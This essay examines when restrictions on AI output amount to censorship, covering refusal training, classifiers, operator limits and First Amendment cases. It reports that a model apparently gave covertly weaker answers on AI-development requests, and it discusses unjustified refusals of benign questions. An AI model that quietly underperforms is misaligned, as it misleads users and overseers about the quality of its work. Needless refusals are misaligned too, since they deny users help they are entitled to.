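# When Restrictions on AI Output Count as Censorship

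## How AI models withhold answers, and the free-speech law involved

AI models such as OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude can write an answer to almost any request, but the companies that build them limit what they will write. A model may decline to explain how to make a weapon, leave out an awkward fact about a politician, or send a biology question to a weaker model. An *output restriction* is anything that makes a model withhold, shorten or alter an answer it could otherwise give. Critics of these restrictions often call them censorship, and some researchers use the word too.

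Whether a restriction on AI output counts as censorship depends largely on who imposed it, why, and whose speech it affects. In the United States, the main relevant law is the First Amendment, which forbids the government from abridging freedom of speech but does not place the same limit on private companies. Private companies impose most output restrictions, though governments can write rules for them or pressure them informally. A restriction may also be bad even if it breaks no law.

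### Six points at which an answer can go missing

A nursing student might ask how botulinum toxin, the active ingredient of Botox, paralyzes a muscle. Pharmacology textbooks explain that the toxin stops nerve endings from releasing acetylcholine, the chemical that signals a muscle to contract. The toxin is also one of the most poisonous substances known, so the student's harmless question uses the same vocabulary as a dangerous one.

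Developers can withhold an answer before a model exists by leaving the relevant material out of its training data. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes language models trained on data without text about dual-use biology, which can serve both medicine and weapons. The models kept their general abilities and resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training, on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words), meant to restore the missing knowledge. Developers of specialized biology models also leave out data. According to *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026), the makers of Evo 2 excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes plants and animals.

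If a filter like this removed the passages on botulinum toxin, the student would get a vague or mistaken answer and would not be told that anything was missing. The developer, who could have trained a better-informed model, made that choice earlier, so strictly speaking the model is not withholding something it could say. Sometimes a model avoids a topic without anyone at the company having chosen this. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (Noels, Bied and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that even Western models avoid topics banned in China when prompted in Simplified Chinese, but not in Traditional Chinese. The paper gives this as a case of state censorship reaching a model through its training text.

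A developer can also leave the knowledge in place and train the model to give a *refusal*, a response that declines all or part of a request. In its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) tells them to follow instructions except in specific categories that call for refusal or "safe completion". *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) describes refusal training as teaching a model to judge the intent behind a request and then comply or decline. Safe-completion training instead scores the answer, with a larger penalty for more severe unsafe content and a reward for direct or indirect help. OpenAI found that GPT-5, trained in this new way, was safer on dual-use prompts than its older model o3 and also more helpful. A model trained to refuse might give the student a one-line apology, while one trained for safe completions would more likely explain the mechanism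 but leave out anything about producing the toxin.

Many people reach a model through an *operator*, a business that builds a product on it and writes standing instructions that users usually cannot see. *Claude's Constitution*, which Anthropic uses to shape Claude's behavior in training, gives the example of an airline that tells its customer-service assistant not to discuss the weather. Claude should follow the instruction because the airline plausibly wants to avoid seeming to predict delays. An assistant limited to flight bookings would also turn away the nursing student, even if no one had judged the question dangerous. Operators may restrict what Claude does but may not turn it against users, and Claude should always be willing to tell users what it cannot help with so that they can look elsewhere.

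Separate, smaller AI systems may also check the conversation. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes these *classifiers*, which detect requests or outputs in a protected area. A classifier meant to block help with serious physical or digital harm is one kind of *hazard filter*. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with a filter that caught almost all biology questions and passed them to a less capable model. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the user sees a notice of the switch and a label naming the model that answered. So in June the student would probably have received a correct account of botulinum toxin from a weaker model. In August Anthropic narrowed the filter, which cut these switches by about 85 percent in its tests. Fable 5 should now answer most everyday educational questions itself,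 but dual-use toxicology questions still go to the weaker Opus 5.

The student's question is close to that line, and its wording may not determine whether the model switches. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including attached files and search results, so a toxicology paper in the conversation could trigger the switch by itself. If the user has turned off automatic switching, the conversation pauses instead. Not every classifier guards against physical or digital attacks. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists one that blocks attempts to extract the model's internal reasoning, without providing a substitute answer.

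The *usage policy*, the contract terms on what customers may do with a model, underlies these mechanisms. Such policies typically forbid help with weapons but let people learn how a toxin works, so the student could comply fully and still trigger the classifier. The policy also affects answers through operators, who must accept it and take responsibility for how people use Claude on their platforms. This gives a cautious operator some reason to block all discussion of toxins.

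Finally, a company can restrict who gets a model, or who gets it with looser safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are the same model. The public can use Fable, but only approved customers can use Mythos, whose safeguards allow work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes similar access to that newer model for vetted organizations. Through its *Life Science Research Special Access Program*, OpenAI gives selected institutions a less restricted service after considering factors such as their biosafety and security controls. A toxicologist at an approved institute and the nursing student could therefore type the same words into the same underlying model and get different treatment. The student would see no refusal and would simply be unable to get the less restricted product.

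### Open refusals and silent omissions

After an *open refusal*, the user knows that the model has withheld something and can rephrase, complain or go elsewhere. A *silent omission* is harder to notice because the answer looks complete. Noels and colleagues call open refusals "hard" censorship and silent omissions "soft" censorship. They count error messages, canned replies that recur word for word, and refusals that the model composes itself as hard censorship. They attribute error messages and canned replies to filters outside the model and composed refusals to its training, so a composed refusal may appear on one attempt and not on the next.

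Silent omissions are much harder to measure. The researchers used 156,486 answers from 14 models to the request "Tell me about" a named political figure, covering 2,371 people. Refusals made up 3.3 percent. No neutral standard exists for what a full answer contains, so the researchers identified omissions by comparing the models' answers. If enough models mentioned a person's link to, say, a war crime, they counted its absence from another model's answer as an omission. This is a sensible proxy, but it cannot detect an omission that most models share, and a model that lacks the information may appear to be withholding it. The researchers acknowledge that they often cannot establish intent, and their definition of "censorship" does not require it.

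Anthropic disclosed one deliberate case in a single paragraph of Fable 5's 319-page system card, a document of safety disclosures. The model would quietly give weaker answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the company expected this to affect about 0.03 percent of traffic. Researchers protested within hours, including some who normally side with Anthropic on safety. Much of their anger was about the concealment. The company apologized and said it would make the limit visible, but it kept the limit. Askell and Carlsmith had ruled out something very similar for Claude's own conduct. Claude may decline part of a task without giving reasons, but it should not be "deceptively sandbagging", that is, giving poorer work while implying that it is the best it can do. The covert limit came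 from Anthropic's safeguards and not from a choice by the model, but users could not have seen the difference.

Even when a model refuses openly, users may not know the rule behind the refusal. Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025), in *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, repeatedly asked models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek to reproduce Wikipedia text on 421 social issues. Refusal rates ranged from 1.2 to 3.9 percent depending on the model, and some changed without announcement. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began declining far more text related to Israel. Users who received one of those refusals would not know that the model might well have complied in July.

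### State action, content and viewpoint

None of this by itself gives an American user a constitutional claim against the company. The First Amendment applies only to *state action*, meaning conduct attributable to government. The Supreme Court defined state action narrowly in *Manhattan Community Access Corp. v. Halleck* (2019). New York City had chosen a private nonprofit to run the public access channels on Manhattan's cable system, and state rules required those channels to be open to everyone. Two producers made a film critical of the nonprofit, which aired the film and later suspended them. They sued and lost 5–4.

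Justice Brett Kavanaugh's majority opinion said that a private body can count as a state actor in a few circumstances: when it performs a function that government has traditionally and exclusively performed, when government compels its action, or when government acts jointly with it. Hosting other people's speech is not enough by itself. The four dissenters thought the city had acquired an interest in the channels and had delegated the running of a public forum to the nonprofit. An AI company usually has weaker ties to government than the nonprofit did, since no city selected it and no rule requires it to serve everyone equally. The First Amendment therefore does not restrict the company's own refusals unless government compelled them or took part in them.

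When government does act, the free-speech analysis depends largely on the kind of rule it makes. A *content-based restriction* limits speech because of its subject or message, as a statute forbidding AI models to discuss toxins would. A *viewpoint-based restriction* treats one side of a disputed question worse than another. An example would be a statute that let models call cosmetic Botox dangerous but not safe. A limit on the electricity that data centers may draw at night would be neither, even though it might reduce the number of answers.

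Courts normally apply *strict scrutiny* to content-based laws. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest and is narrowly tailored to it, so the law usually fails if a less restrictive measure would work as well. In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court struck down a law meant to protect children from indecent material online. The Court accepted that Congress had good reason to protect children, but found that the law suppressed a large amount of speech that adults had a right to exchange. Laws occasionally survive strict scrutiny. In 2015 the Court upheld Florida's ban on judicial candidates personally asking for campaign money.

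Some narrow categories of speech, such as true threats and incitement to imminent violence, get little or no protection. Even within these categories, laws that take sides are suspect. In *R.A.V. v. City of St. Paul* (1992), the Court struck down an ordinance against certain fighting words (face-to-face insults likely to provoke violence) because it punished only those about disfavored subjects such as race or religion. The terms "content-based" and "viewpoint-based" can also describe a company's rules, but courts apply strict scrutiny only to state action.

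### The listener's right

The nursing student wants to receive information, which American law also protects to some extent. A 1962 statute required the Post Office to hold certain mail from abroad that officials judged to be communist propaganda, and to deliver it only if the addressee returned a card requesting it. Corliss Lamont, a pamphlet publisher, objected when the Post Office held a copy of the *Peking Review* addressed to him. The Supreme Court struck down the statute without dissent in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). Justice William O. Douglas wrote for the Court that having to ask the government for such material would deter people from reading it, especially those with sensitive jobs.

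The Court based its decision on the addressees' rights and did not need to decide whether a foreign publisher had any. The *listener's right* is the right to receive information whether or not its source has speech rights. It could matter a good deal for AI, because if Congress banned explanations of how toxins work, the student might have a claim even if a model has no speech rights. But the right applies only against the government. Lamont could use it against the Postmaster General, but would have had no such claim against a bookshop that declined to stock the magazine.

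### Balkin's triangle

Most of these cases are disputes between a government and a speaker or reader. The legal scholar Jack Balkin considers that two-sided model outdated. His *Free Speech Is a Triangle* (2018) describes three groups: states and bodies such as the European Union; speakers of every kind, from newspapers to trolls; and the private companies whose infrastructure people need to speak online, including social media firms, search engines and payment systems.

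In *old-school* regulation, the state punishes speakers directly, through fines, prison or other penalties. In *new-school* regulation, the state regulates infrastructure companies, which then police the speakers. Balkin's examples include Germany's NetzDG, a law that required social media companies to take down many kinds of forbidden speech within 24 hours of a complaint. Companies also regulate users on their own initiative, through terms of service and software, which Balkin calls *private governance*. For example, several internet firms cut off neo-Nazi sites after the 2017 Charlottesville march without any state ordering them to. Fining the author of a poison manual would be old-school regulation, and fining any AI company whose model explains poisons would be new-school. Anthropic's biology classifier is private governance to the extent that the company chose it freely.

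States have practical reasons to target companies rather than speakers, who may be numerous, anonymous or abroad. A company is easy to find and wants to keep its market. If it faces penalties for strangers' speech, it will tend to block too much of it, a problem called collateral censorship. It may also block speech before any court has ruled, which resembles a prior restraint. Balkin also describes a feedback loop in which governments demand more of companies as their filtering improves, because the companies can no longer claim that they are unable to comply. An AI company that already runs classifiers on every request would find that claim especially hard to make.

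Balkin does not want courts to impose the First Amendment on private governance. If social media companies had to follow the same rules as a city, they could hardly ban hate speech or require real names, and most users would find the result worse. He wants the companies to respect free-speech values and give users fair procedures. He compares their present rule to a nineteenth-century autocracy that protects basic freedoms but answers to public opinion only in limited ways. The companies he discusses, however, mainly carry or rank what other people have written. When the nursing student asks about botulinum toxin, the model composes the reply, so it is much less clear which corner of the triangle the AI company occupies.

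## Definitions of censorship

Balkin's triangle sorts restrictions on speech by who imposes them, without settling which ones are censorship. Lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists define that word in at least four ways, and a restriction that meets one definition may fail another. Five invented cases bring out the differences:

- A user asks how to build a bomb from household goods. The model refuses because its developer judged such instructions dangerous.
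- An adult asks for a sexually explicit story about two adults. The model refuses because the developer wants to sell to schools and banks.
- A user asks for a satirical sketch about their country's president. The model refuses because the developer wants to stay out of political rows. No official asked for this.
- A user asks for the history of a city, and the answer leaves out a massacre that government troops carried out there. Nobody outside the company knows why.
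- A banking regulator, worried about bank runs, asks a developer to stop its model from speculating about which banks might fail. The regulator issues no order, but the developer adds a filter.

### Suppression by government

The narrowest definition of censorship covers only acts of government. Robert Post's introduction to *Censorship and Silencing* (1998) describes the traditional subject of censorship scholarship as the state's "direct control" of expression, a phrase from the literary scholar Annabel Patterson. American lawyers have a practical reason to use this definition, because the First Amendment restrains only government. Wu (2018), in *Is the First Amendment Obsolete?*, traces the modern doctrine to the First World War, when the federal government imprisoned the Socialist politician Eugene Debs for a speech that questioned the draft. The law that grew out of such cases rests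 on the assumption that the main threat to free speech is a government that punishes speakers.

By this definition, refusing to write the bomb recipe, the erotic story or the satire is not censorship, because a company made the choice. Whether omitting the massacre is censorship depends on why the model omits it. In China, AI services must register with the Cyberspace Administration before they launch, and CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment* (2026) counts 611 generative AI services that had done so by November 2025. A Chinese developer that trains its model to omit a massacre may well be doing what the state requires. But Osmonbekov's *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate* (2026) reports that two American models, GPT-4o and Claude Opus, leaned closer to the Chinese government's position when researchers questioned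 them in Chinese. If they picked this up from Chinese-language training text that lacked newspaper articles the state suppressed years ago, it is unclear whether the state also censored the models' answers.

The bank filter is also hard to classify, because the regulator only asked for it. The historian Ada Palmer discusses a similar case in *Tools for Thinking About Censorship*. Pressure from Congress led to the Comics Code Authority, whose censors were stricter about Black characters than white ones. They objected to a drop of sweat on a Black astronaut's forehead because readers might mistake it for blood. Such objections caused delays, which gave publishers a reason to depict fewer Black heroes. Palmer argues that if we insist on separating state action from self-censorship, we have to say that the government did not censor *Black Panther*. That seems too narrow, since the process began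 with the government.

The definition can also be too wide. Post points out that a government cannot run a school or a library without preferring some books to others, and critics regularly call those choices censorship. A city makes the same kind of choice when it limits its chatbot to questions about garbage collection. Limiting the word to bans and punishments would exclude these cases, but it would also exclude the regulator's request.

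### Suppression by private bodies

Some acts that almost everyone would call censorship involve no official decision. In 1933, German university students burned books in several cities. The Nazi state had its own censorship program, but the students acted independently. A definition of censorship that covers these burnings must include acts by private people.

Some broader definitions of censorship focus on power. *Curating Under Pressure* (2020), from the National Coalition Against Censorship (NCAC), an American advocacy group, extends the word to private bodies because they often have more power than the state to silence artists. In a 1993 passage that Post quotes, the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon similarly describes censorship as the silencing of powerless people by powerful people who use the state's power as cover.

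Under this definition, all three refusals could be censorship if the developer has enough power over what people can read and write. It is hard to say how much power is enough. A model with a billion users and a hobbyist's model could refuse the same request for satire in the same words, and only the popular model's refusal would count as censorship. Power alone is also too broad a test, because a dominant company would be censoring whenever it capped the length of answers.

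*Private Censorship*, by the philosopher J. P. Messina, instead defines censorship by the reason for the suppression. Under this definition, censorship is an attempt to suppress expressive content on the grounds that it is dangerous, that it threatens moral, political or religious orthodoxy, or that it is "inimical to the material interests" of whoever is trying to suppress it. The censor can be a state, a company or a crowd, and the attempt does not have to succeed.

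Messina reaches this definition by rejecting a simpler one, on which anyone who intentionally stops or discourages someone from expressing an idea is a censor. The simpler definition would include a professor who marks students down for speaking without raising their hands, even though the professor wants an orderly class and has nothing against what the students are saying. An editor who turns down an article for lack of space is not censoring either. But in Messina's view, CBS did censor when it cut a musical short about Chinese censorship from its series *The Good Fight* to protect its business.

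On Messina's definition, withholding the bomb recipe counts as censorship because the developer thinks the recipe is dangerous. Withholding the erotic story and the satire counts because the developer fears for its sales or reputation. An airline's booking assistant that refused the same erotic story as off topic would not be censoring it, just as a biology professor who keeps questions to biology is not censoring anyone. The bank filter may involve two censors: the regulator, who thinks the speculation is dangerous, and the developer, who either agrees or wants to stay on good terms with the regulator. The missing massacre counts only if someone meant to suppress it, not if the model ran out of room in a two-paragraph history.

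So whether a refusal is censorship depends on the developer's motives, which outsiders often cannot see. The reasons a model gives for refusing are weak evidence of those motives. Dai and colleagues found that models that declined to repeat Wikipedia text usually cited length, content policy, possible misinformation or legal risk. On Messina's definition, a refusal would be censorship if it came from a real fear of lawsuits, but not if it came from a real concern about length. But Dai and colleagues doubted that Wikipedia text exposes companies to much liability, so the legal explanation may not be the true one. GPT-4.1 was especially likely to cite length, but that explanation could hide a political objection.

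Material interests may also be too broad a ground to apply to a business, which considers revenue in most of its decisions. A refusal also may not suppress anything, since CBS removed a scene that already existed, whereas nobody has yet written the satirical sketch. An AI company is in some ways like a novelist who turns down a commission for a satire, which suppresses nothing, and in other ways like a printer who rejects a finished satire, which might suppress it.

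In *The Possibility and Defensibility of Nonstate 'Censorship'*, Cohen and Cohen define censorship as one agent intentionally denying another some liberty to express themselves or communicate, whatever the reason. They accept that this covers shushing someone in a theater, hanging up on a telemarketer and rejecting a manuscript without review. They also require the denial to succeed, so if a model refuses to write a satire but the user gets it by rephrasing the request, the developer has only tried to censor. Their strongest argument against the view that only governments can censor is that it would make the word "government" in "government censorship" redundant. But a definition broad enough to include shushing does little to explain why anyone would object to a model's refusal.

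### Selection that we reject

The legal philosopher Frederick Schauer thinks this difficulty is built into the concept of censorship. *Silencing oneself, silencing others* (Candea, 2019) summarises his argument in the essay "The Ontology of Censorship". Schauer rejects the usual picture, in which a censor interferes with a speaker who already knows what they want to say, because nobody starts out free of other people's influence. The language we learn from others supplies the rules that make speech possible, and those rules make some things impossible to say. Librarians, editors and teachers then select from what remains. If censorship means limiting what people can express, it is everywhere, and the word no longer distinguishes censorship from anything else.

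People nevertheless still use the word "censorship" for particular acts. Schauer argues that they are judging who should have the authority to decide on content. Many Americans accept librarians choosing a library's books, but would object if the government or a pressure group told the librarians which ones to drop, even though the shelves might end up the same. Schauer concludes that censorship is "inevitable, necessary and desirable", but that it matters which group does it. He adds that people can also allege censorship to protect their own authority.

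We cannot apply this definition to the five cases until we decide who ought to choose. Few people mind a company deciding to withhold bomb recipes, so few would call that refusal censorship. People disagree about whether an AI company should judge an adult's taste in fiction. Many would say that neither a company nor a state is fit to judge political satire or to decide which massacres belong in a history. A banking regulator knows a lot about banks, but people do not normally let it decide what the public may read about banks.

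Candea, an anthropologist, suggests that people accept such authority when they see some proportion between the limits experts impose on others and the limits they accept themselves. Members of the French film classification board, for example, are not allowed to discuss a director's intentions or make value judgments about a film. By that test, a developer that publishes rules for its models and keeps to them has a better claim to refuse the satire than one that decides case by case in private.

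Post objects to the wider view that censorship is everywhere because it tends to treat a criminal conviction, a market and a literary convention as the same kind of thing. On that view, James Joyce's struggle to publish *Ulysses* looks much like a client's trouble getting a word in with a lawyer. Schauer partly avoids this problem by explaining why people single out some cases as censorship. But on his account, calling something censorship already assumes that the wrong group is deciding, so it cannot support an argument for that conclusion.

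### Definitions in machine-learning papers

Researchers who test models need a definition they can apply to thousands of answers. In *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025) treat censorship as refusals tied to the suppression of politically sensitive content, as distinct from refusals for safety. Under this definition, refusing to write the satire is censorship, but refusing to provide the bomb recipe or the erotic story is not. Their study excludes omissions, so it does not cover the missing massacre. The bank filter counts as censorship only if bank failures are a political subject. It makes no difference that a government agency asked for the filter, although the researchers note that censorship often reflects outside regulation or pressure.

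Their test does not match this definition very well. They assembled 3,600 politically sensitive prompts, had GPT-4o extract the topics of each, and then asked models only whether they could answer questions about those topics. They counted a refusal of this milder question as censorship. A model that refuses to write the satire but is happy to take questions about the president would pass. The researchers also calculated each model's *susceptibility*:

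S = 1 − R_c / R_r

Here R_r is the share of the original prompts that the model refused, and R_c is the share of the milder questions that it refused. If R_r is 40 percent and R_c is 4 percent, S is 0.9, meaning the refusal rate fell by nine-tenths. In their results, the researchers take a high S as a sign of little censorship, because the model will discuss the subject once the provocative wording is removed. In their introduction, they suggest the reverse, that fewer refusals after political content is removed point to political censorship. Both readings are defensible, so S is hard to interpret.

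Noels and colleagues count omissions as "soft" censorship. Their general definition covers any deliberate restriction of outputs that the developer considers harmful, so the bomb recipe and the erotic story would both qualify. Their measurements, however, do not require intent, and they counted an omission only if at least 80 percent of the models had mentioned the missing fact. Omitting the massacre would therefore count only if most other models mentioned it. Their automated check for refusals, or "hard" censorship, was sometimes wrong. When asked about Michael Collins, Gemini replied that two prominent people had that name, an Irish revolutionary and an American astronaut, and the check recorded a refusal.

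A model's written reasoning can be better evidence of an omission than other models' answers. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) compares DeepSeek's reasoning with its final answers to find what it calls "semantic-level censorship". If the reasoning mentions the massacre and the answer does not, the model evidently had the information. But the omission may not be censorship, since any summary leaves things out, and this method cannot detect the omission of facts that the developer removed from the training data. A model can also avoid a question by changing the subject. According to *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026), Chinese-developed models do this more when they answer in Chinese, so counting only refusals makes them seem more willing to answer than they are.

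Pan and Xu, in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), come closest to the government-only definition. They put 145 political questions to models from China and elsewhere and compared refusals, length and accuracy. The differences were smaller on less sensitive questions, so they concluded that technology and markets could not fully explain them. The comparison suggests that government censorship influenced the Chinese models as a group, but it cannot show who caused a particular omission.

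None of the five cases gets the same verdict under every definition:

| Case | Government only | Messina | Schauer | Machine-learning papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bomb recipe | No | Yes, because of danger | Seldom, as few dispute the company's authority | No for Yadav and colleagues; yes on Noels and colleagues' general definition |
| Erotic story | No | Yes, because of business interests | Disputed | Same as the bomb recipe |
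| Satire | No | Yes, because of business interests | Yes, for people who think companies should not judge satire | Yes, though it may pass Yadav and colleagues' test |
| Missing massacre | Only if a state caused it | Only if someone meant to suppress it | Yes, for people who want historians to decide | "Soft" censorship if most models mention it |
| Bank filter | Unclear, as there was no order | Yes, possibly by both parties | Depends on the regulator's authority | Depends on whether the subject is political |

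### Whether censorship is always wrong

Under Messina's definition, withholding the bomb recipe is censorship, but that doesn't imply that the developer did anything wrong. In Messina's example, CBS executives cut a scene with accurate bomb-making instructions shortly before a tense political rally because they think airing it would very likely cause violence. If they are right, cutting the scene is permissible and perhaps a duty. Cohen and Cohen also separate the question of whether something is censorship from whether it is wrong.

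Ordinary usage often merges the two. Human-rights advocates tend to use the word as shorthand for problematic restrictions, as *Censorship amid academic excellence* (2026) notes. The disadvantage, as the philosopher Susan Dwyer explains in *Censorship*, is that if censorship is wrong by definition, calling something censorship merely asserts what the censor denies and gives no reason to stop. Yadav and colleagues come close to this definition when they ask whether a refusal is a legitimate safety measure or censorship. A model can legitimately refuse a political request, such as writing 500 fake letters from voters, and can unjustifiably refuse one with no political content, such as a nursing student's textbook question.

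Messina draws on John Stuart Mill, who argued that suppressing a true opinion deprives people of the truth, while suppressing a false one deprives them of the clearer understanding that comes from seeing it challenged. Mill also thought that people who suppress opinions are too confident of being right. These arguments are a serious objection to refusing the satire and a stronger one to hiding the massacre. They have much less force against withholding the steps for building a bomb, because those steps are not an opinion.

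### Five questions to ask instead

Much of the disagreement arises because definitions of censorship give different weight to the same few facts. People can often establish those facts without agreeing on what "censorship" means.

The decision to restrict an output may have come from the developer, an operator, a regulator or a state whose censorship shaped the training text. Sometimes more than one of them contributed, as with the bank filter.

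The appropriate response to a restriction depends on whether the reason for it is danger, orthodoxy, money or lack of space. The reason stated in a model's output may not be the developer's.

Restrictions differ in whose speech they affect. A user who asks for a satire may want to publish it under their own name, so the refusal affects what they can say. The user who asks about the city's history wants to learn something. The bank filter may also keep readers from seeing doubts that analysts have already published about a bank.

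Restrictions differ in whether the user can tell that something was left out. When CBS cut the short from *The Good Fight*, it showed a notice on screen saying it had censored the content, but the reader of the city's history gets no such notice.

Whether a restriction counts as censorship may depend on what alternatives remain. Messina argues that people can usually escape private censorship fairly easily by going to another platform or a library, whereas leaving a country is hard. Mill feared that social pressure could leave fewer means of escape than the law. Cohen and Cohen treat censorship as a matter of degree that depends on how many people it affects, how effectively, in how many settings and for how long. A user who cannot get the erotic story from one model can try another, or write it. But if the banking regulator makes the same request to every large developer, and they all comply,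 switching between their models will not help.

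## Speaker or intermediary: whose speech an AI output is

A charge of censorship needs someone whose speech or reading the censor restricts. When an editor kills a column, the columnist and the readers can complain. When a model declines to write a satirical sketch about the president, no sketch exists, and a computer program would have written it. If a law caused the refusal, the complaint might belong to the developer, the user who asked for the sketch, someone who wanted to read it, or nobody.

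Hardly anyone thinks that today's models have speech rights. In *Artificial Intelligence and the First Amendment*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) says they have no more of these rights than toasters or blankets do. The closest precedent concerns Blackie the Talking Cat, whose owners disputed whether they needed a business license. In 1983 a federal appeals court ruled that Blackie was not a "person" under the Bill of Rights.

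The other candidates are harder to dismiss. Sunstein imagines a law that forbids AI to make negative statements about the president, and he is sure it would be unconstitutional. But a law violates the First Amendment only if it violates somebody's rights, so a challenger would have to identify whose rights this law violates.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

An American court first faced the question in a lawsuit over the death of Sewell Setzer III, who was 14. He used Character.AI, an app for talking with chatbot characters, and became attached to one that imitated Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*. According to the complaint, he took his own life moments after telling the chatbot he would "come home right now" (Brittain, 2025, *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother’s Lawsuit Over Suicide*). In October 2024 his mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker, Character Technologies,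 along with its founders and Google, which had close business ties to it. Her claims included negligence, wrongful death and product liability.

The First Amendment can apply in a private lawsuit because a court that orders damages is using government power. The defendants asked the court to dismiss the case on First Amendment grounds. They compared the chatbots to characters in video games, which the Supreme Court has held to be protected expression. They also argued that a victory for Garcia would violate Character.AI users' right to receive speech.

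Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed in May 2025. She was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", and wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM [large language model] are ...". The defendants had likened chatbots to other media but, in her view, had not explained the resemblance. She allowed the company to assert its users' right to receive the output. She also allowed product liability claims about the app's design, such as its lack of age checks, but not about ideas expressed in it.

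The law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, finds the remark about strung-together words baffling, because stringing words together is what speech is. He thinks a court could reasonably ask who the speaker was, but not whether there was any speech. He suspects that the defendants caused some of the confusion by emphasizing what users had a right to receive, which avoided saying who had produced it. That way, they could still deny being publishers if someone later sued them for defamation.

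Conway only declined to hold that the outputs were protected speech, at a point when neither side had presented evidence. Some accounts make the order broader than that, including one from the Tech Justice Law Project, which represented Garcia and took from the order that the outputs "are not protected speech". A defendant has no automatic right to appeal such a ruling immediately, and the free-speech group FIRE filed a brief in support of letting Character Technologies do so. In January 2026 the companies agreed in principle to settle this and several other families' lawsuits. According to Fortune (2026), they did not disclose the terms, and the court filings contained no admission of liability. JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports that the court then dismissed Garcia's case, with 90 days to finalize the settlement or reopen the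 case.

Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* reported in July 2026 that courts had given no definitive guidance on the question. The next answer may come from another Florida case, in which a widow alleges that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan the 2025 shooting at Florida State University that killed her husband. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the suit. According to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, she replied that OpenAI cannot hide behind the First Amendment.

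### Salib's argument by elimination

The law professor Peter Salib argues in the *Washington University Law Review* that AI outputs are not protected speech because none of the possible speakers qualifies. In his view, words are protected only when someone with First Amendment rights communicates through them. A model may well be communicating, but it has no such rights. A Belgian professor in Belgium also lacks them, though the professor's words are certainly speech. The developer has rights but is not trying to say anything in particular, because a general model is designed to produce almost any output. The user also has rights, but is asking for something they have not thought of. The last candidate is the company as a corporation. Salib argues that a corporation can assert only the speech rights of the people who make it up, so if no engineer at OpenAI is speaking through ChatGPT, OpenAI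 is not speaking either.

Salib cares about this because he wants Congress to be able to pass safety laws. A law might stop a developer from releasing a model that produced the formula for a new chemical weapon in testing. If that formula were protected speech, the government might have to show that it was intended and likely to produce imminent lawless action, which would be very hard to show for a test result. If it were not protected, a much weaker justification would be enough.

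An argument by elimination is only as good as each elimination, and Salib's critics dispute nearly all of them.

### The developer

In a short essay, "Freedom of Speech and AI Output" (2023), Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson suggested that AI outputs are often their creators' speech. Corbin Barthold makes the case at greater length in *AI + 1A* (2026). Barthold, a lawyer, wrote it for the think tank TechFreedom and has since joined NetChoice, a technology trade group.

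Barthold begins with the rule that selecting and arranging material is itself expression, even when the material comes from other people. The Supreme Court has applied that rule to newspapers and parades, and in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) extended it to social media feeds. Barthold argues that an AI model's outputs likewise reflect its developer's editorial choices, because the developer selects the training data, sets the goals of training and decides what the model should refuse. As evidence, he cites the scandal in early 2024 when Google's Gemini generated pictures of Black Nazis and Asian Vikings. He argues that people were angry at Google because they understood that it controlled the opinions behind the pictures.

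The Gemini example proves less than he thinks. People also blame a carmaker for bad brakes, and that does not make brakes an opinion.

Salib's main objection is that a developer gives a model general values rather than particular messages. GPT-4 can describe the mating behavior of the western corn rootworm, but probably nobody at OpenAI has anything to say about rootworms. He compares training to raising a child. If a mother teaches her daughter to be kind, and the daughter says she loves Aunt Jennifer, whom the mother can't stand, nobody would take this as a message from the mother. The designer of a video game with a political point, by contrast, works to keep the game consistent with that point.

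Barthold replies that speakers do not need that much control, and that a human choice somewhere in the process is enough. Jackson Pollock, for example, did not know where each drop of paint would land. In *Hurley* (1995), the Supreme Court protected the organizers of a St. Patrick's Day parade even though they let in almost everyone and had no single message.

But Pollock could look at a canvas before he showed it to anyone, and the marchers in *Hurley* were people with messages of their own. A developer sees almost none of its model's answers before users do. Salib therefore seems right about the rootworm. He is less convincing about subjects the developer has made a decision about. He describes training as a way to instill very general values, but OpenAI's Model Spec and Claude's Constitution now describe in considerable detail how a model should behave. An answer about abortion that a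 developer trained its model to give looks much more like the developer's speech.

Even some opponents of broad protection allow for this. David Atkinson, Jena Hwang and Jacob Morrison accept that protection becomes more likely the more a developer directs a model toward a distinct output, though they think an insignificant filter would not be enough. Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center took a middle position at a September panel of the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), saying that some of what developers do is expressive and a lot of it is not.

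### The user

Sunstein gives the simplest argument for treating an AI output as the user's speech. If someone prompts a model for an attack on the president and the government forbids the result, he argues, the government is regulating a person, and the AI is "the person's instrument". Barthold adds that the First Amendment also protects the tools of speech. A special tax on a newspaper's ink and paper would violate it, even though ink and paper are not themselves speech.

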